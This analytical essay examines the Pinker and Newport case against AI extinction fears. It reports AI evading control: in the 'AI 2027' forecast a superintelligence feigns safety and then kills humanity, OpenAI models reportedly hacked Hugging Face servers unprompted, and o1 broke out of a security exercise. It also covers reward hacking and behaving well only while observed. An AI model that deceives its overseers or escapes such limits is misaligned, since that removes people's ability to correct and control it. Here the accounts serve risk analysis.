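# Pinker, Newport and whether only visible, near-term threats should count in judging AI existential risk

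## What the dispute is about

Steven Pinker and Cal Newport are two of the best-known academics who reject the claim that artificial intelligence may destroy humanity. Pinker is a professor of psychology at Harvard University who has written several books on human progress and reasoning. Newport is a professor of computer science at Georgetown University who writes books and a weekly essay on technology and work. Both accept that AI can do harm. Their critics say that they count only immediate and obvious threats, and that this method fails when a harm is improbable, unprecedented and irreversible.

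An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. An epidemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. The fear that AI could cause an existential catastrophe usually concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, which people might be unable to control. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with an example he finds incredible, taken from "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have made it safe, covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030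 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle.

### How the argument unfolded

Pinker set out his doubts in 2018 in *Enlightenment Now*, a book about human progress with a chapter on existential threats. In a passage that *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes and disputes, he complained that writers on technological risk give little thought to the psychological effects of a "drumbeat of doom". *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, took Pinker's side against another critic and treated the disagreement over AI as a difference of opinion rather than a factual error by Pinker. In 2022 Pinker debated the nature of intelligence with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. By March 2023 he was objecting to how people who fear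 AI reason. He wrote that they add "one dubious assumption after another" to an abstract chain, in a passage that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).

That same month, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed the request, but many specialists in AI policy objected. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) says the quarrel revealed a budding conflict, partly about identity, between people most worried by AI's existing effects on society and people most worried by what powerful AI might do later. This quarrel had already shaped the debate when Newport made his arguments in 2026.

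The current round of the dispute began in July 2026, when experimental models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face, on their own. On 5 September Newport published an op-ed in *The New York Times* arguing that we should attend to the harms of present systems. The Catalan newspaper Ara reprinted it four days later in *Will AI lead us to extinction?* (2026).

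By then the subject was front-page news. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than a hundred million views within a day, according to Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a hostile history of the movement behind these fears. Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety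 researcher who had long expected the technology to develop gradually and safely, as now seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

The warnings met resistance at once. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do. Newport replied on 10 September. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he predicted "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carried on as they were. In a second op-ed, published on 24 September, he called on Congress to find out what experiments OpenAI and Anthropic are running and why. He summarised the op-ed four days later in *It’s Time to Investigate the AI Labs* (2026).

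Pinker's part in the autumn's argument started as a personal quarrel. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote "AI 2027", had grown angry at Pinker's posts on social media, and on 20 September he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and listed his arguments instead. Alexander answered them on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), where he also called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker replied on 23 November with the long essay that opens with "AI 2027", and four days later he appeared on the podcast of the magazine *Skeptic*, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

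Robbins (2026) points out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous, both want governments to regulate it and neither wants a ban. Robbins's conclusion that they differ only about the nature of the machine seems too quick, because Robbins also awards points for a clash over numbers. Alexander puts the odds that AI kills everyone at 25 to 30 per cent, and Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

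### What the numbers mean

People in this debate call such a figure "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom. It is a subjective probability, a number for how confident a person is in a claim, as in "I'm 90 per cent sure I locked the front door". A frequency, by contrast, comes from counting repeated cases. If the bus was late on 12 of the last 60 mornings, it was late 20 per cent of the time, and anyone with the record can check that.

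A single outcome can't show whether a subjective probability was right, since a door, for example, is either locked or it isn't. But one can check a forecaster's record over many statements by seeing whether the things the forecaster called 90 per cent likely happened about nine times in ten. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made such checks possible by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast that everyone will die.

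When there are records of similar events, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. If three of the last ten cafés on a street closed within a year, 30 per cent is a reasonable first guess for the eleventh. The cases chosen as comparable are called the reference class, and the estimate depends on that choice. The new café might be compared with all cafés in the city or only with those run by first-time owners, and the two groups may fail at very different rates. People disagree even about which reference class to use for extinction by AI.

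Expected value joins probabilities to stakes. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, or

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each v its value. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 200 chance of a £100 prize has an expected value of 50p, so a buyer who pays £1 for it loses 50p on average. The same arithmetic gives enormous losses great weight. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths, before anyone counts the generations that would never be born. The sum is only as good as the probability that goes into it, however, and that is the figure in dispute.

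Published figures are also easy to compare wrongly because they describe different events. Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters that AI might cause. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, and the largest would kill one person in ten worldwide. Harford reports that the systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. Extinction would also kill that many people, so their probability of extinction can be no higher. Hubinger puts the chance of a far worse outcome above 10 per cent within ten years. Differences in definition cannot explain this gap, so either at least one of the estimates is badly wrong or such numbers are much less informative than their precision suggests.

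### Three claims inside one complaint

The critics attribute to Pinker and Newport something like an "observable-threat rule": only threats that people have already observed or that are close at hand should count in assessing risk. The rule combines three proposals, about evidence, decisions and priorities, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

The evidence claim is that only mechanisms people have observed can support an estimate of risk. Engineers can estimate the chance that metal fatigue will bring down a bridge because they have watched metal weaken and crack, in laboratories and in real collapses. Nobody has watched a superintelligence take over a country, so on this view there is no basis for putting the risk of extinction by AI at 20 per cent or at one in a million. Someone who holds the evidence claim strictly therefore cannot conclude that the risk is tiny,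 but sceptical writers can slip from "nobody has shown this" to "this is very unlikely" without noticing.

The decision claim is that a risk nobody can quantify should not move us to act. Most people reject this in ordinary life. A driver whose mechanic says "I can't give you odds, but I don't like the look of those brakes" does not usually take the car onto the motorway. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, rejects the claim for AI as well. In an interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called a P(doom) of 10 per cent "not unreasonable" and then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Yet he has warned of the danger since he left Google in 2023. Harford takes a similar position. He doubts that trading P(doom) estimates is a good way to begin, but he considers preventing AI from killing everyone a serious subject for discussion.

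Someone can also accept the decision claim without accepting the evidence claim. An insurer might refuse to cover anything it cannot price, yet use engineering models to price a new kind of satellite before any have flown.

The priorities claim is that attention, money and laws should go to present harms first. It requires no view about how to estimate risks. A person could believe in a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still hold that legislators should address fraud and hacking first, because their victims exist now and the remedies are known to work. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines the social effects of automated systems, takes roughly this position in a paper. It concentrates on harms in the present or near future and says that it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects when hypothetical systems receive outsized attention while highly capable models already need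 governing.

Some writers do hold the claims together. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to the full rule. It argues that a focus on extinction distracts from harms "that we can observe today" and that we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. The first argument is a claim about priorities and the second is a claim about decisions. The essay also appeals to rigorous evidence over expert opinion, which covers much of the third claim.

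The separation matters because the critics' main objection does not apply equally to all three claims. If the evidence and decision claims are both true, extinction by AI must be ignored, however bad it would be, because no estimate is possible and a risk without an estimate may not count. Critics say this position cannot deal with improbable, irreversible harm. Under the priorities claim, extinction still counts but ranks lower. A critic can dispute that ranking, but only by comparing the two kinds of harm and what can be done about each.

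The claim that Pinker and Newport count only immediate and obvious threats is their critics' description, not a quotation from either man, and it needs checking against what each has written. Some of the criticism is instead about dismissing the people who give the warnings. In *Why are AI Researchers Concerned About AI Risk?*, Zappable objects that Newport treats them as "weird" members of a subculture whom readers may ignore. A reader's comment under Newport's essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* is closer to the complaint about near-term threats. The commenter, a safety researcher, agrees with Newport that superintelligence will not arrive within five years and that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, do not lead to it, but denies that this is any reason to stop discussing it. The researcher asks Newport to say so loudly if he thinks superintelligence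 is impossible in the way that time travel is.

A person can doubt that AI poses an existential risk without holding that only visible, near-term threats count. Someone who argues, from what is known about minds or machines, that superintelligence will not come or would not turn on us has considered an unobserved threat and judged it weak. The argument may be bad, and events may refute it, but it does not ignore threats that are not yet visible. When Newport writes of superintelligent machines that "We have no idea how to create such machines", he is making a claim about the state of engineering. Pinker's objection that his opponents misunderstand intelligence is likewise a claim about intelligence. The critics' description fits either man only to the extent that he also treats the absence of visible danger as a reason to set the threat aside.

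## Pinker's case against AI extinction scenarios

Pinker's doubts about AI began as a small part of a general argument about doomsday predictions. In 2018 he adapted the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* into an essay for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. He wrote that climate change and nuclear war are real threats and nowhere near solved. He considered mass starvation and resource exhaustion less fanciful than killer robots, but said that better farming, falling birth rates and markets had already reduced those threats. He put extinction by AI in the same class as the Y2K bug, a flaw that many people expected to bring down the world's computers on 1 January 2000.

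Some of Pinker's reasons concern AI itself, such as whether an intelligent machine would want power. Others would apply to any catastrophe that nobody has yet seen, and these invite the complaint that he counts only visible threats.

### Numbers for rare disasters

Pinker wrote that risk assessments "fall apart" when they deal with highly improbable events in complex systems. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often civilisation ends, so a probability of 0.01 or 0.00001 for some disaster reflects only how confident the assessor feels.

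He extended the objection to estimates that look more scientific. Researchers who count past wars or cyberattacks often find that their sizes follow a power law, a pattern in which events ten times as large are rarer by a constant factor:

P(X ≥ x) = Cx^(−α)

Here X is the size of an event, x is any given size, C is a constant, and α determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Under such a law, extreme events are improbable but not astronomically so. In principle, one could extend the curve past the worst war on record to estimate the chance of a worse one. Pinker objects that the few data points at the extreme end scatter away from the curve, so the estimate means little.

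Such readings are fragile. Suppose, as a made-up example, that we cannot tell from the records whether α is 0.5 or 0.7. A war a thousand times as deadly as the wars we have good data on would be about 32 times rarer than those wars if α is 0.5, and 126 times rarer if it is 0.7. The two estimates differ by a factor of four, and both assume that the pattern continues where there are no data.

Torres, a scholar of existential risk, went through part of the chapter almost sentence by sentence in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*. Pinker had concluded that all we know is that very bad things can happen, which Torres considered reason enough to spend modest sums on preventing them. Torres also denied that extinction is highly improbable, citing an informal survey of experts by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose median estimate for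 human extinction before 2100 was 19 per cent. Citing the survey misses Pinker's point, because the experts' estimates are themselves subjective probabilities.

Surveys do bear on another of Pinker's claims, made in a 2019 reply to Torres, that most AI researchers dismiss the existential threat. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Pinker can therefore no longer claim that most specialists agree with him, but he can still argue that their estimates are guesses.

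Pinker also argued that the numbers are too high, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it (the availability bias) and give more weight to bad news than to good. Commentators who predict disaster also seem serious, while calm ones seem naive. Pinker cited pages of his earlier book in support, but Torres checked them and found no mention of either bias. Torres also listed errors that lead people to underestimate risks, including overconfidence. Vivid stories probably do inflate some people's estimates, but Pinker gave no evidence that people who study these risks err mostly by overestimating them.

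Eight years later, Pinker still dismissed such numbers, this time as moods. In November 2026, he noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at one in five in one essay and one in three in another, which made it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. But Pinker does not object to odds in general. In his September open letter, he agreed with Alexander that bets help people find the truth, as long as somebody can verify the predictions.

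### Y2K and other failed doomsdays

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. In the 1990s computer scientists warned that at midnight on 1 January 2000 many machines would mistake 2000 for 1900 and crash or malfunction. The feared results ranged from wiped bank balances to launched missiles, and organisations around the world spent about 100 billion dollars on repairs. Pinker, who had once written low-level software, was in New Zealand at the time, where midnight came early and nothing happened. He compared the programmers who took credit for this to a man who sells elephant repellent and cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works.

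The joke points to a real difficulty, because we should expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs worked or there was little to repair. To tell which, we need to look at those who made no repairs. Pinker wrote that many countries and small businesses had taken their chances without preparing and had no problems either. He added that very few programs both contained the flaw and did the kind of arithmetic on the current year that would have made them fail.

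The unprepared countries and businesses are the best evidence in the passage, but they are not a controlled comparison. A country that did little about Y2K may also have had fewer computers running its banks and power stations. A small business with off-the-shelf software could have received a corrected version without deliberately preparing. We can learn little from New Zealand's uneventful midnight unless we know what New Zealanders had already fixed. A fair test would compare organisations with similar systems, some repaired and some not.

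Torres traced the passage to a *New York Times* article of about 400 words and its accompanying documentary video, which are more mixed than Pinker's account. According to the article, much of the alarm was overblown but there were "legitimate concerns". The video cites the US Senate's final report on Y2K, which found that government and industry had averted a crisis for about 100 billion dollars, and adds that they may have overspent by 30 per cent. If so, about 70 billion dollars went on work that needed doing. The narrator says that most embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, did not need fixing, which is a weaker claim than Pinker's "very few". The article also credits the Y2K work with helping the financial markets to reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Pinker mentions none of these points.

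Some who defend the repairs had a stake in them. John Koskinen, who complains in the video that the public never grasped the size of the effort, had led the US government's preparations. Nobody can now say with confidence how much would have broken without the repairs. That uncertainty also counts against Pinker's claim that the threat was "barely more serious than the lettering" on a street prophet's sandwich board.

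Y2K is an odd model for AI because programmers knew what the flaw was and exactly when it would strike, and they could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. If the repairs prevented serious harm, people acted on a warning before anyone got hurt, which is what those who fear AI are asking for. If the repairs were mostly unnecessary, experts exaggerated a flaw that they understood rather well, and we should expect them to do no better with machines that nobody has built. Pinker drew only a modest lesson, writing that Y2K does not show that every warning is a false alarm but is a reminder that we are open to "techno-apocalyptic delusions".

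Pinker also had a longer list of failed prophecies, which starts with the Hebrew prophets. Torres objected that prophets and climate scientists have quite different grounds for their predictions, and that grouping them together makes the scientists look foolish. The list is also subject to what Torres calls an observation selection effect: anyone looking back will find that every prediction of human extinction failed, because nobody would have survived a correct one. This effect doesn't apply to predictions of smaller disasters, which would have left survivors to record them. The predicted mass famines and exhausted mines that never came are therefore fair evidence that writers on such subjects overstate their case.

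### Whether talk of doom does harm

Pinker thinks the warnings themselves do damage. He wrote in 2018 that false alarms can start wars, and gave the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. He also argued that people have limited money, brainpower and worry, and that putting nuclear war on a list with "exotic scenarios with minuscule or unknown probabilities" makes it feel less urgent.

Pinker worried most about fatalism, because people who believe humanity is finished anyway may see no reason to give up fossil fuels. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who believed that our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that, with the future so grim, "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

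The survey shows that the same people tend to hold both opinions, but not that warnings caused either one. A gloomy temperament might account for both. Torres found no data behind a related claim that Pinker took from the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, that fear of collapse is a major reason why Americans are not happier. Fear instead motivated Torres to enter the field. Torres also pointed to David Denkenberger, a researcher who takes existential risk very seriously and whose book on feeding people after a global catastrophe Pinker had cited. These two examples are no better evidence about the general public than Pinker's survey. In the poll of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, though, 72 per cent wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority, so serious worry had not made that group passive.

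Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, objected that whether AI deserves a share of our limited resources depends on how serious the danger is, which the argument from limited attention does not establish. The military examples are a poor fit too, since Pinker wants people to discuss nuclear weapons and presumably would not stop them because such talk once fed an arms race. Freitas-Groff shared some of the worry about distraction, having seen a few people excuse bad manners or harm to animals in the name of the long term. But Freitas-Groff reported that most safety researchers avoided hyperbole, and that they objected strongly to the suggestion that they should spread more awareness of the risk.

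That defence was reasonable in 2018, but Coxon's resignation post shows that it is much weaker now. Pinker's open letter appeared less than three weeks after that post, under a line stating that the dangers of AI are real "but doomerism may be counterproductive". The evidence on fatalism is too thin to support a claim much stronger than "may be".

Torres also objected to Pinker's use of quotations. To show the pull of apocalyptic thinking, Pinker had quoted the political economist Eric Zencey, who wrote that there is "seduction" in it. Zencey told Torres that the words were accurate but "taken completely out of context", because people use them to suggest, wrongly, that he doubted the ecological danger. Pinker answered in 2019 that he had quoted an apt saying and had attributed no such doubt to Zencey, who had also told him that the seductiveness of an idea "doesn't make it wrong". Readers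 of the original passage could easily have come away with the wrong impression, but the dispute has no bearing on AI.

The charge that Pinker attacks straw men is more serious. He wrote as if people who study existential risk spread despair, but Torres quotes Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found the field, saying its point is to take a sober look at what could go wrong. Pinker also gave no source for the "techno-apocalyptic" belief that ours is the first civilisation able to destroy itself. Torres doubts that any reasonable person holds this belief, given how many earlier civilisations collapsed.

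### Chains of assumptions

By 2023 Pinker was writing specifically about how people reason about AI. In an exchange with the political writer Richard Hanania, part of which Marginal Revolution reprinted, he complained that the discussion had become disconnected from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and "real AI". People start with a couple of assumptions, he wrote, and keep adding others, compounding their ignorance each time, until they are "way beyond the land of experience or plausibility".

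"AI 2027" was published after this remark but illustrates it well. The ending in which everyone dies happens only if somebody builds a superintelligent AI and then its deception, factories and weapons all work. Any of these steps might fail, so the whole story is less likely than its least likely step.

A person can accept that and still fear extinction, since the story describes one route and there may be many others. Alexander also denies that his argument needs a long chain. In his open letter, he reduces it to the claims that GPT-6, a recent OpenAI model, is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point this intelligence will exceed our own. This chain is short because it stops at superhuman intelligence. Getting from there to extinction requires further claims about what such a machine would do and whether people could stop it, and Pinker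 disputes those as well.

Pinker also argued in 2023 that extinction scenarios leave out the "countless messy and unanticipatable nuisances" of the real world. Elaborate plans do run into broken parts and uncooperative people, and a machine's plan for conquest would too. But a company's plan for keeping its machine under control would run into the same problems, so it's not obvious that they support Pinker's case.

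### What intelligence is

The first of the four arguments in Pinker's open letter is about the nature of intelligence. He had made the same point to Scott Aaronson in 2022. He says those who fear AI treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and place animals, dull humans, clever humans and AI on a line that ends in an all-knowing superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. A chess program can beat every human player and be useless at everything else. He also holds that any such system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

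Alexander replies that ability is more general than this. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander points out that Pinker himself has written ably about it. Researchers have since found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Alexander sees the same pattern across generations of AI. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

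This answers the objection that "smarter" has no meaning when we compare different kinds of mind. It doesn't show that intelligence is a single thing, because a common factor is only a pattern in test scores, and several causes could produce it. Newer AI models have usually had more computing power and more data of many kinds than older ones, which would raise many scores together whether or not one ability lies behind them all. But Alexander's argument doesn't require a single ability, because if many abilities rise together, so does whatever danger comes with them. He accepts that progress will level off some day but says that nobody has a good argument for expecting this to happen just below the human level. Pinker's own doubts about further progress, which Alexander traces back to 2019, have not held up well.

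Pinker's argument is stronger on the need for experiments. Alexander mentions, as a sign of AI's progress, that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But solving a mathematical problem doesn't require a laboratory, so the result doesn't settle whether an AI could design a working biological weapon by reasoning alone. If it could not, it would need equipment, time and probably human help, each of which would give people a chance to notice.

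With this limit, a superintelligence would be less magical but could still be dangerous. The physicists who built the first nuclear weapons also had to experiment, and they were far from knowing everything. Alexander's argument requires a machine that is "significantly smarter than humans", a phrase Robbins quotes, while "perfect omniscience" comes from Pinker's description of his opponents. Robbins reports that in November Pinker still called intelligence a mechanism, "not an elixir".

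### Motives and safeguards

Pinker argued in 2018 that people who expect such a machine to turn on us, if somebody builds one, confuse intelligence with dominance. The two go together in humans because of how we evolved, but an intelligence designed by engineers need not come with a lust for power. He has kept to this view. The question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power appears in the description of his November 2026 podcast episode with Shermer.

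Pinker's critics usually grant that being good at solving problems does not entail wanting to rule, but they argue that a machine could seek power without ambition or malice. For example, an AI whose only goal is to raise the value of a pension fund would have a reason to acquire more money and computers, because they would help it do so. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then fail. Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence, because machines with very different goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps.

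Pinker had considered roughly this kind of harm, in which a machine causes collateral damage while pursuing a goal we gave it. He thought it required two absurdities. Humans would have to be clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and the AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. In his 2019 reply to Torres, he added that nobody builds a complex technology to serve one goal at any cost, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. In September 2026, his first example of a scenario he finds "preposterous" was still the standard illustration of the fear, an AI that converts human bodies into paperclips.

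Pinker's point about stupidity conflates understanding an instruction with caring about it. A tax adviser may know exactly what a law was for and still help a client get around it. A machine could likewise understand what its makers wanted and pursue something else.

Pinker's point about testing is harder to dismiss, since companies do test their systems. But developers shape a modern AI's goals by rewarding good behaviour during training, not by programming the goals directly, and the AI may learn something that merely went along with good behaviour, such as making work look finished. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals beyond those its builders intended. Tests catch this fault only if it shows up during testing, and in "AI 2027" the machine behaves well for as long as its makers are checking. The Hugging Face break-in shows that builders' safeguards can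 fail even at a leading company, but it is not evidence of a wish for power and fell far short of a catastrophe.

Pinker has another answer, which Robbins reports from the November essay. AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, and Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand control over to the machines. Robbins sides with Pinker because Alexander has, in Robbins's view, too low an opinion of human nature, which is a weak reason. The protection lasts only as long as the dependence does, and in the forecast that Alexander co-wrote, the factories and solar panels are built before the killing starts. Whether anyone would let an AI run its own supply of power and chips is a question about companies and governments that a theory of intelligence can't settle.

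The two sides disagree less about safeguards than their language suggests. Somebody has to work out which safeguards an AI needs, and safety researchers do that work. Freitas-Groff thought in 2018 that these researchers' worldview was largely compatible with Pinker's. Pinker nearly agreed in 2019, though with exasperation. He accused Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who worries about badly designed systems, of imagining outlandish machines with no safeguards and then announcing that we must have safeguards. "Well, yes; that's the point," Pinker wrote.

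Pinker and Alexander differ more over which measures would be enough. According to Robbins, Pinker's list in November includes legal liability and payment for harm. Liability makes companies careful because they expect to pay for damage afterwards, so it suits risks like fraud or a cyberattack. It does little to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect damages. Alexander wants limits on computing power. Robbins says that neither man wants a ban, but that Alexander sees only two possible futures: either alignment research succeeds, or minds smarter than ours are permanently banned. Alexander's opposition to a ban therefore depends on how the research goes.

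### Which of the three claims Pinker holds

Pinker does not apply the observable-threat rule to every risk. Nobody has seen a war between two sides with large nuclear arsenals, yet he calls nuclear war an unmistakable threat and wants the arsenals reduced to zero. He welcomes the tracking of asteroids big enough to cause extinction, though none has struck in human history. He even counts remedies that do not exist yet, such as a NASA proposal to cool a supervolcano by pumping water into it, which Torres calls only a thought experiment.

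Pinker holds part of the evidence claim. He denies that anyone can put a meaningful number on extinction by AI, but he does not say that only observed mechanisms can support a judgement. His own case consists largely of judgements about a machine that nobody has observed, for example that it would need experiments and would not crave power. His phrase "minuscule or unknown probabilities" is a problem because an unknown probability might not be minuscule. To show that it is, he needs his arguments about machines and their makers, because the history of failed prophecies cannot show this.

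Pinker rejects the decision claim, at least outside AI. Torres quotes a passage on terrorism from *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, where Pinker says the statistics are a reminder "not to dismiss the worst-case scenarios" even though they cannot show how likely those scenarios are. This amounts to taking a risk seriously without an estimate of its probability. On AI, he now supports regulation and separates "AI safety" from "AI doom", so he does not think uncertainty about the odds is a reason to do nothing.

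Pinker makes a modified form of the priorities claim. He wants us to rank threats and put our effort where it is most needed, but he ranks them by how well founded they seem to him rather than by how near they are. He places climate change near the top, for example, though it will do much of its damage over many decades.

Critics can still point to passages where Pinker writes as if the lack of precedent settled the matter. In the 2019 letter he called the AI threat "completely hypothetical" and contrasted it with climate change, which is real. In 2023 he complained that people who fear AI were no longer reasoning from experience. Yet he thinks it is worth looking for undiscovered asteroids that could hit Earth, and such a collision is also hypothetical.

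## Newport's case for attending to the harms of present systems

Pinker argues mainly from the nature of intelligence and the history of failed prophecies, while Newport argues from how today's AI systems work. He made his case at length in a November 2025 podcast episode about the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has warned about rogue AI since the early 2000s and had recently published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares.

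In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, Newport breaks Yudkowsky's argument into three steps: we already struggle to control AI; AI will inevitably become far more powerful; and an AI that powerful, if it doesn't care about us, will kill us as a side effect of its own projects, as builders destroy an ants' nest to put up a skyscraper. Newport disputes the first two steps but mostly doesn't challenge the third.

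### Unpredictable or uncontrollable

Yudkowsky gave two examples of lost control. In the first, ChatGPT gave a suicidal sixteen-year-old advice that nobody at OpenAI wanted it to give. In the second, o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, was doing a security exercise that required breaking into a server and reading a hidden file, but the organisers had forgotten to turn the server on. The model found another opening they had left by mistake, got out of the system it was supposed to stay in, and started the server with a command that copied the file out directly.

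Newport replies that neither case shows a machine with a will of its own. Such a system is built around a large language model, a huge table of numbers that can only take in text and put out a likely next word. An AI agent is this model plus a control program, which is ordinary code that people write. The control program sends the model a description of the situation and a request for the next step, carries out the answer, and repeats the process.

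The unpredictability comes from the model. Developers train it by making it guess the next word in enormous amounts of text and adjusting its numbers after each guess, so nobody knows what rules it follows. They then tune it with a much smaller set of good and bad answers, which makes bad answers rarer, but an unusually worded question can still produce one. Newport thinks that in the security exercise the model was repeating a workaround that people had often described online. He compares an agent with powerful tools to a golden retriever with a weedwhacker strapped to its back, which may wreck the television without planning to. He recommends being careful about which tools we give an agent.

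Dotterrer, a regular listener to Newport's podcast, objects in *In Defense of Superintelligence* that control doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. Yudkowsky had told Klein that he preferred to ask how powerfully a system steers events rather than whether it "wants" anything. A chess engine steers the board towards checkmate whether or not it wants to win. Dotterrer adds that OpenAI's engineers had no doubt tried to prevent this kind of cheating, so the exercise shows a failed attempt at control.

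Dotterrer has the better of this exchange, partly because of what Newport wrote ten months later. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* describes agents whose control programs store a goal, keep track of the situation and keep pursuing the goal, sometimes for days. Unlike a dog with a weedwhacker, such an agent looks for another way in when it finds a door locked, even if its language model only guesses words. Newport can still say that somebody chose to connect the tools and could disconnect them. But that depends on people continuing to write and limit the control program, and he mentions reports that companies are letting agents change parts of their own code.

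### Self-improvement as an assumption

Newport was angrier about the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. He argued that no engineer can say how to build one, so believers fall back on recursive self-improvement, in which people build an AI slightly smarter than themselves, that AI builds a smarter one, and so on. He called this "a nice rhetorical trick" because it lets believers predict superintelligence without explaining how it will be built. He thought Yudkowsky was hinting at this loop when he said that AI is grown and not crafted. Dotterrer points out that Yudkowsky was describing ordinary training, in which engineers design the learning process but don't understand what comes out. But Newport is right that many forecasts, including "AI 2027", rely on the loop.

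Newport's main objection is that the idea is circular. A language model guesses what text comes next, so it could write the code for an AI beyond human design only if its training text contained examples of such code. There are none, because nobody is clever enough to write them. He added that AI was failing at much simpler programming, and cited a chart on which traffic to "vibe coding" services, which write programs from plain-language requests, had fallen since the summer of 2025. He also said that making models larger had stopped bringing large gains. Dotterrer accepts this last point but says it affects when superintelligence might arrive, not whether it can.

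The circularity argument is weaker now than when it was made. Dotterrer replied at the time that models learn patterns and can use them to produce things that nobody has written before. The OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had no existing solution to copy. The chart was also weak evidence because, according to Dotterrer, it left out popular coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. By September 2026, Newport himself was writing that millions of software developers use coding agents every day.

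A model that can find a new proof might still be unable to invent better AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test by the research group Epoch AI. The group chose a training method that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It asked AI models that had never seen the paper to discover an equally effective method of their own. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is only one method, but an AI ready to take over its own development should have come closer.

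Dotterrer had a weaker kind of self-improvement in mind. People still direct the research, but AI makes them faster, and the better AI that results makes them faster again. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Either something changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using the term more loosely.

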